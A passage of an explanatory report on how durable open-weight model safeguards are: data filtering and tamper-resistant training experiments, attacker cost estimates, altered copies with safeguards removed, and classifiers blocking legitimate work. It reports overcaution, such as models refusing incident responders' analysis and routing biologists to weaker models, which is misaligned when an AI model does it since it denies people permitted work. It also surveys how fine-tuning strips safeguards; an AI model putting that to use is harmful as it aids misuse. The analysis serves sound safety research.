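where *a*(*θ*) stands for the weights after attack *a*, *H* measures harmfulness, *D* measures the damage to ordinary abilities and *λ* sets how much that damage counts. Refusal training would have *H*(*θ*) in place of the first term, which is why it gives no reason to prefer weights that are hard to change.

The idea is sound, but the average covers only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, and a real attacker can choose another. Casper and colleagues point out that each existing method trains against a narrow class of tampering, and suggest that training against a more varied set of attacks might also protect against new ones.

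So far the methods have done poorly in outside tests. One of the best known, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76 in TamperBench. It also cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18% before anyone tampered with the model. Hossain and colleagues attributed 8 points of that loss to misformatted answers, but the rest came from wrong answers. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much ability, and few people would download it.

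Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied them to three models. On both models that had been through ordinary safety training, four of the defences changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Against a deliberately weakened attack, careful tuning of one defence lowered the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but on another model the score with the same defence was still 0.41. None of the seven defences withstood the attacks at full strength.

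These results agree with the survey by Casper and colleagues. Inventors of defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack these defences, the best last several hundred steps and many last only dozens. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after the model has processed several examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. The gap is probably due to the choice of attacks rather than dishonesty, since inventors test the attacks they had in mind while designing the defence and outsiders try others.

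### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Casper and colleagues suspect that methods applied after training may never change a model deeply enough. O'Brien and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey, tried to keep knowledge of biology related to biological weapons out of models from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design, on 550 billion tokens, but removed different documents from the training data for each. They tested the models' knowledge with published questions that are themselves fairly harmless.

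A training set of this kind contains hundreds of millions of documents, and reading each one carefully would be too expensive, so the filter works in two stages. In the first, a simple program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which another AI model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. If it finds fewer than two, the document goes straight into the training set, as more than 90% of documents did.

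In the second stage, a small classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document contains the unwanted knowledge, and discards the document if the estimate is above a threshold. In a test, the word list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. For example, a newspaper article about a flu outbreak might well be flagged for using two of the terms, and the classifier can then keep it.

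Building and running both stages of the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The researchers also trained a model with a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. Guessing would score about 25% on both biology tests in the table.

| Average score before any tampering | No filter | Both stages | Word list only |
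|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| Biothreat questions, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 25.7% | 24.4% |
| Four tests of general ability | 56.1% | 57.4% | 55.5% |

Filtering kept the models from learning most of the targeted material. Their multiple-choice scores stayed above chance, perhaps because comparing the options can sometimes reveal the right one without knowledge of the subject. The strictest filter lowered general ability scores by about half a point, and the two-stage filter didn't lower them at all. O'Brien and colleagues concede that removing so many documents could have effects that these tests do not detect.

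They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, about where the experiment ended. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best earlier defences they tested.

One of those defences was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Before any tampering, it protected the models about as well as filtering did, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with almost no biology in it, quickly undid circuit breaking. The same fine-tuning taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, whereas the filtered models had little to recover.

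In addition to filtering the training data, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false biology. They had another AI system rewrite the scientific papers to include errors, then added the altered papers to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

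Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a relatively large number, but O'Brien and colleagues say that it is not much in absolute terms, and that a person who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Computing is cheap, so they place more hope in the difficulty of finding suitable text. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers that experts had put together. Anyone teaching a model to help with a real weapon would need a more dangerous collection and the knowledge to assemble it. It is unknown how much harder that would be.

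### When the missing information is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions they wrote from the summaries of biology papers. Filtering kept scores down when the prompt contained only the question, but the filtered models did well when it also included the summary with the answer.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with hazardous text whatever its source. Models with both defences resisted answering even when given the passage. But no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together, and anyone with the weights can combine the two.

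This gap is serious because people now routinely connect models to search engines and document collections. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a dangerous fact is easy to search for, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. That is a fair answer for single facts, but it is less convincing for a long project in which a model might read forty papers, identify two that conflict and explain which to believe.

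Human experts search the literature in their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may hold for models. If so, filtering training data would reduce the help a model gives even when it has a search tool, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models. Until somebody runs one, filtering is best seen as a way to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, which may or may not make the model less useful to a person who has the right documents. The 2026 paper *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* rates filtering among the most durable defences available but advises developers to combine it with others.

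### What happened with gpt-oss

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the best-documented case of a developer attacking its own model before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) began by training the model further until it refused almost no unsafe requests, which left its general abilities intact.

They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, with the methods OpenAI uses for its own leading models. In biology, the resulting model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

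OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers also judged the altered gpt-oss to be below "High", both for biology and chemistry and for hacking. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

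The safeguards on gpt-oss had not lasted, so the case for publishing it rested on the model's limited ability. That case gets weaker as models become more capable, and a developer could hardly make it for a model like Claude Fable 5.

Filtering also seemed to have little effect on gpt-oss's biology ability. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in the model's training data by about half. It had not done this for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to be better at biology. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally.

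The gpt-oss comparison and Deep Ignorance don't necessarily conflict, because they tested different amounts of filtering. The gpt-oss comparison tested the removal of half the relevant data, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it in Deep Ignorance. If 1,000 documents explain a laboratory technique and a developer removes 500, the model can still learn from the other 500. The two models in the gpt-oss comparison also differed in other ways, whereas the Deep Ignorance models were nearly identical apart from the filtering. The gpt-oss comparison is therefore good evidence that removing half the data is not enough, but weak evidence about thorough filtering.

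Outsiders can seldom tell which kind of filtering a developer has done. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most popular open-weight language models of 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, usually in a paragraph or less. Only the gpt-oss report described tests of tampering, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

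### Whether the results hold for larger models

The 2026 filtering experiments used smaller models than Deep Ignorance did, so they can show trends but not establish what would happen at full size. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the Deep Ignorance models.

Encouragingly, filtering a subject out of the training data weakens larger models more in that subject, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. Rathi and Radford removed medical content token by token, keeping the harmless parts of each document. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in the sciences outside biology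 or in the humanities.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, which a misuser might try to use to help design a virus. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. The paper also cites work that found this trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

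Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size, with a modest amount of computing. Larger models took more computing to restore, but each step of training takes more computing in a larger model anyway. As a share of their original training, larger language models needed less fine-tuning to catch up in Rathi and Radford's study, while larger protein models needed more in the study by Maiwald and colleagues. Nobody can yet say with confidence that filtering will be harder to undo in a model the size of Kimi K3. Attackers are also less likely to lack the data they need, at least for this kind of protein model, because viral sequences are in public databases.

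Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering last longer. Their models learn from the filtered data as usual, but every 50 steps they take one step on some of the removed documents in the opposite direction, so that they get worse at predicting them. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*ℓ*(*θ*; kept text)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇*ℓ*(*θ*; removed text)

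where *ℓ* is the model's prediction error, ∇*ℓ* is the direction in which the weights *θ* would have to move to increase it fastest, *η* is the size of a step and *c* makes the suppression steps larger. The method resembles unlearning, except that it happens while the model is still forming.

The subject was again medicine. The table shows how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

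| Tokens of medical text needed | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 130,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest model size, suppression made the filter about 20 times harder to undo, with almost no effect on the model's general prediction error. It made the model somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine. The added protection grew with model size, whereas RMU added little at any size.

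Even so, 2 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, and O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million tokens. The two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested when a filtered model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one, and a model can get much better at that by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers. Answering questions about viruses requires specific facts. Their unfiltered models were also small and trained on relatively little text, so they were easier to match. The figure of 10,000 steps therefore comes from one experiment with one kind of test, and a developer could not assume that its own filtered model would last as long.

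*Beyond Data Filtering*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines the knowledge to a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can erase before release. A filter has to find every relevant document, but with this method even unlabelled documents on the subject had most of their effect on the reserved parameters. Maiwald and colleagues note that with methods of this kind, the developer could also keep an unerased copy for trusted users.

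### Knowledge, skill and willingness

Filtering works best on a subject that a model can learn only from a fairly small and recognisable set of documents. Parts of biology are like this. A model is unlikely to work out how a particular virus behaves from unrelated documents, and the papers that explain it use words that rarely appear elsewhere.

A tendency to be offensive or comply with harmful requests is different, because it doesn't depend on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. Earlier studies had found them sometimes easier to jailbreak. A model that has learned ordinary English has nearly everything it needs to write an insult, so a few examples are enough to bring out the behaviour.

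Those earlier studies concluded that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. If that were also true of knowledge, filtering would make refusals worse, and a developer would have to choose between the two safeguards. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not start refusing ordinary ones. It apparently learned to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so the filtering method matters.

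Hacking falls somewhere between knowledge and general skill, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question. A developer could remove descriptions of particular attacks from the training data. But finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding programs, and a filter that removed everything useful for that would also remove programming textbooks, bug reports and much ordinary code. The model would then be no use to people who repair flaws. Models also acquire much of their programming skill by practising on tasks late in training, which filtering documents does not affect.

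The same difficulty can arise within biology. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering out a narrower scientific topic did not give lasting protection, perhaps because neighbouring topics teach much of the same material. A developer can remove a wider field, but this makes the model less useful to biologists. For fraud there is hardly anything to remove, since a phishing email needs only good prose and some facts about the victim, which the criminal can put in the prompt.

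## How much time and money the protections cost an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues measured the strength of their filter, the most durable built-in safeguard in the published tests, in steps of fine-tuning. Their longest attack ran for 10,000 steps on a model with about 7 billion parameters, and an estimate published in 2026 puts its computing cost at roughly $200.

The attack restored only part of the knowledge that filtering had removed. *The Open-Weight Problem* reports that the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered ones on dangerous biology after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Recovering the rest would have cost more, so $200 is a minimum, though even ten times that would be only $2,000.

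FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for the best-protected hosted models by combining common tricks at random would cost more than $14,000. The attacker has to pay again if the host learns of the jailbreak and blocks it, whereas altering a downloaded model is a one-time cost.

### How quickly the price falls

Undoing a safeguard gets cheaper every year, even if nobody finds a better way to do it. Computing hardware does about 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year. Better algorithms have also cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level about threefold a year. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 4.2 a year. This combined rate is much less certain than the hardware rate, because algorithmic progress comes in jumps and a method that makes training from scratch cheaper may reduce the cost of fine-tuning by less.

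If the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, a safeguard that has to stay above an attacker's budget *B* for *t* years must cost at least this much to undo today:

*C* = *B* × *gᵗ*

Suppose that governments need three years to set up DNA screening and other defences, and that the safeguard should keep out anyone with less than $10,000 to spend on computing. Undoing the safeguard today must then cost about $27,000 (10,000 × 1.4³) at the slow rate, or about $740,000 (10,000 × 4.2³) at the fast rate.

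The $200 result falls short by a factor of about 140 at the slow rate and 3,700 at the fast one. Filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best earlier defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Closing the smaller gap would take about two more advances of that size, and closing the larger one would take between three and four.

### Whether size helps

The leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than the one in the $200 estimate, and altering a larger model should cost more. A simple rule for how much more is

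*C* = *C*₀(*N*/*N*₀)*ᵏ*

where *C*₀ is the known cost for a model with *N*₀ parameters and *C* is the cost for one with *N* parameters. If *k* is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to alter. If *k* is 2, it costs a hundred times as much, and if *k* is 0.5, only about three times.

The table shows how large *k* must be to meet the three-year target. The first two columns of results start from the $200 estimate. The last two are for a hypothetical safeguard fifty times as strong, which would cost $10,000 to undo at 7 billion parameters.

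| Model size | *k* needed from $200, slow rate | From $200, fast rate | From $10,000, slow rate | From $10,000, fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Nobody has measured *k* for a safeguard on models of these sizes. One reason to expect it to be near 1 is that the computing needed to train on one token grows roughly in proportion to model size. If large and small models need the same number of tokens to recover an ability, *k* is about 1. However, larger models tend to learn more from each example and may fill gaps using what they know about related subjects, which would push *k* below 1.

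Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with medical text give rough estimates of *k* for small models. With filtering alone, the number of tokens needed fell from 130,000 to 100,000 as the models grew about ninefold, which implies a *k* of about 0.9. When the researchers also trained the models to get worse at the removed text, the number rose from 390,000 to 2.09 million over the same range of sizes, which implies a *k* of about 1.8. Their largest model had only about a billion parameters, so neither figure can safely be applied to Kimi K3, but the difference suggests that a developer's choice of method can affect *k*.

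If *k* were exactly 1, undoing the filter on a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $80,000. That cost would fall to $10,000 in six years at the slow rate, or in about 17 months at the fast one.

Even $80,000 may be an overestimate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. An Alibaba model listed in data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time. If Kimi K3 used the same proportion, the cost would be about $7,500, already below the target.

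### What the computing bill leaves out

The tests behind these figures are only a proxy for the real danger. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models published questions about biology, and a model might recover its score on those long before it could help anyone through a difficult experiment. If so, undoing the filter would actually take more time and money. But an attacker who needed help with only one step could stop much earlier than the researchers did.

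The $200 covers only computing. If a skilled engineer charges $100 an hour and takes two weeks, the labour costs $8,000, or forty times as much. The attacker also has to find suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues consider a more promising barrier. For small models, skill and data are probably bigger obstacles than the price of computing.

The skill barrier is falling, though. AI companies are trying to build agents that can do AI research, and fine-tuning a model is a fairly routine part of that work. A person who could not write the training code may soon be able to have an agent do the fine-tuning.

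Some attackers would hardly notice the extra cost. Suppose a biological attack costs $50,000 for materials and laboratory work. Raising the cost of undoing the filter from $200 to $10,000 increases the total from $50,200 to $60,000, about a fifth. The increase would deter few people who could pay the first sum. A higher price matters more if it deters people before they have spent anything on a laboratory.

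An attacker also won't pay more to repair a model than to train a new one, which limits what any safeguard of this kind can cost them. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens and attacked it with 305 million. If a token costs the same in training as in the attack, training the whole model would cost about $360,000, so no safeguard on a model of that size could meet the $740,000 requirement. The real limit is probably lower, since an attacker could leave out most of the training data.

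The limit falls over time too. Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences, cost an estimated $10 million to train. Scientists used it in 2025 to design a virus that infects bacteria, and the virus worked in the laboratory. If Evo 2 had a perfect safeguard, an attacker would have to train an equivalent model from scratch. The cost of doing so would fall below $100,000 in a little over three years at the fast rate, or in almost 14 years at the slow rate.

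In practice, an attacker can often avoid all of this by choosing an equally capable open-weight model that has no filter.

### How long the open-weight models take to catch up

A hosted model's safeguards can keep a new ability from the public only until someone releases an open-weight model that also has it. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore the longest the safeguards can delay an attacker. The delay is shorter if a good jailbreak spreads first, and there is none for abilities that open-weight models already have, such as writing a convincing phishing email.

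*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the latest measurement of the general lag, from 3 December. It found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The 64-day figure is more relevant to safeguards because that is how long Fable 5.1's level of general ability was available only with a host's protections.

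A two-month lag is short even compared with those of recent models. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The Chinese models are about three months ahead of the American ones, so a ban on American open-weight releases would have little effect on the overall lag for now.

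Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average general lag of open-weight models at four months for the first part of 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

Public tests may understate the gap because developers can train their models to do well on them. In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

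Open-weight models have lagged further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short exercises that test one skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a whole network, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these simulations. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

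General benchmarks can hide large differences in models' cyberattack ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's cyberattack ability in July, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. On general benchmarks, it was only about three months behind.

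In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, that is just below GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165), both from April, and well below the leading closed models (171). They caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

| Ability | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| General, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
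| General, newest leading model at release | 64 days | Raschka |
| Long software tasks | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

There is little evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the research organisation SaferAI assessed GLM-5.2 as a few months behind on both biological and hacking tasks. That estimate is too vague to plan around, and biology is where hosts rely most on their classifiers.

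Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking in April, and AISI said in July that it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. By December one open-weight model had come close. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months.

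This happened even though Moonshot had tried to make its model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the reduction in October, before it published the weights. Maier adds that Moonshot specifically targeted the model's ability to write working exploits. The company deserves some credit for doing this when no law required it, but the released model was still about as good at attacking a network as a leading closed model from June.

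Many companies can repair their software in five months, but legislatures usually need much longer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would take effect only after an 18-month delay.

Defenders have some extra time while the newest open-weight models are too large for home computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The customer checks that Hadley proposes for companies running open-weight models could therefore remain useful for several months after open-weight models gain an ability.

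### Cheaper to run as well

Once an open-weight model has caught up with a hosted one, it may cost less to misuse. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models reliably solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at advertised prices, about a forty-fifth as much. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it complied after only a few more attempts.

Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users in an update. A hosted model's refusal makes little difference to a criminal who can spend that much on a model that does not refuse.

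### Copies without safeguards

Most people who want an open-weight model without refusals can download one that somebody else has already altered. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Casper's earlier figure of about 7,000 came from a keyword search instead of tags, so the two figures do not show a decline.

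Neither figure is a good measure of danger. A small, outdated model counts the same as one near the frontier, and many people want a model without refusals for fiction or security research. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into "an answering machine".

The newest models matter more than the total, and altered copies of capable open-weight models can appear very soon after release. Stokel-Walker found altered versions of both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the site by 11 November, a week after Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Anthropic had tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in separate tests.

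Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks, but it left up others with similar descriptions and did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and distributing altered models to everybody. Stricter moderation would make altered models harder to get for people who lack the skill to remove the safeguards, at least until they found another site.

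Open-weight models are also popular with ordinary users. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to different models, were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so open-weight models' share of all AI use is probably much lower. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

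This popularity makes misuse harder to spot. If hardly anyone ran open-weight models, a cloud company could treat a customer who did so as suspicious. With so many honest users, the company needs some other sign of misuse.

### Why a release cannot be undone

AISI describes the risk from publishing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The model's built-in safeguards have to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, and an attacker can keep using an old copy after the developer publishes a better-protected version. Tests before release can measure only how much time and money it takes to remove the safeguards with the methods, hardware and prices of that time.

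The harm from an irreversible release may still shrink over time. A model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful to criminals as defenders repair those flaws, if the defenders get to them first. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer, because biological defences take longer to build. A developer deciding whether to publish a model with extensive knowledge of biology has to consider how much time and money an attacker would need to remove its safeguards at any point while that knowledge remains dangerous.

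## What the safeguards block by mistake and who draws the line

Safeguards also block honest users. Only a tiny share of requests to a hosted model come from people who intend harm, so even an accurate classifier will mostly block requests from people who don't. In the United States, the company that sells the model usually decides how much legitimate work to block in order to stop misuse.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

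Suppose, using invented figures, that a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. Only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful, even though the classifier is right about more than 99% of all requests.

A more lenient threshold would lower both numbers. The table shows three settings of the same invented classifier.

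| Setting | Harmful requests stopped, out of 100 | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70 | 2,000 | 29 |
| Middle | 90 | 10,000 | 111 |
| Strict | 99 | 50,000 | 505 |

The averages in the last column understate how many legitimate requests the strict setting blocks for each additional harmful request it stops. Moving from lenient to middle stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 8,000 more legitimate ones, or 400 per harmful request stopped. Moving from middle to strict stops only nine more harmful requests and blocks another 40,000 legitimate ones, or more than 4,400 per harmful request stopped.

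If each wrongly blocked request costs its sender $1, the last step is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful request prevents more than about $4,400 of harm. If a slightly weaker model answers the request instead and the sender loses only 20 cents' worth of help, the threshold falls to about $900. A developer that offers a substitute can therefore justify a stricter setting than one that simply refuses.

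### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose a strict classifier setting for Claude Fable 5. It says the classifiers' safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests they block anyway, was much wider than for any earlier model.

In biology, the classifiers covered nearly the whole subject. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), most requests about biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8. The alternative to launching with such broad classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

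As a result, programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner, but biologists bore most of the drawbacks, which may have been large. Anthropic estimates that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Mythos-class models also did better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The classifiers cover this skill because it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

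According to the launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for people in the affected fields. If security and biology professionals accounted for 4% of sessions, and the classifiers interrupted all of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's, the average would still be only about 4.5%. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the magazine CSO that Fable had passed routine work such as incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8 in early tests. According to the article, reposted on longform.social, the classifiers may have been recognising cybersecurity as a subject without distinguishing attack from defence.

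Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* offers a rough measure of how much safeguards reduce a model's performance in ordinary programming. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Chance may explain some of the gap, but Anthropic acknowledges that handing tasks to older models probably lowered Fable's scores.

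The substitution also made Fable harder for outsiders to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

### How Anthropic narrowed the restrictions

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier that, in the company's tests, reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with clinical tasks.

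Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so Fable was still unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic's assessments found that the model could significantly help a malicious user, and harmless research in these fields can look much like weapons work. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and anyone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against.

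The 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. In the invented example, the developer could reduce wrongful blocks by 80% just by moving from the strict setting to the middle one. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. This suggests a real improvement, but "generally" means the new classifier may miss some requests that the old one caught.

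In June, Anthropic trained a cybersecurity classifier to get the government to lift its suspension of Fable. The classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 later reduced interruptions per session by about 60% for users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. According to the model's system card, its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

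Some of this improvement came from changing the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them, whereas the June suspension came about because Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Under Anthropic's own rules, blocking a request to find vulnerabilities was correct in June but a mistake a few months later, so a classifier's error count depends on what it is supposed to block.

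### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026. To work out what had happened, Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models. The job required submitting large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, which the models' safeguards blocked. The company wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

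The commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on the fuller account Hugging Face gave later that month. They refused a large part of the work, so the investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model privately also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving Hugging Face.

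David Sacks concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who argued that defenders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue has an interest in publicising the refusals because his business depends on open models, but they did happen.

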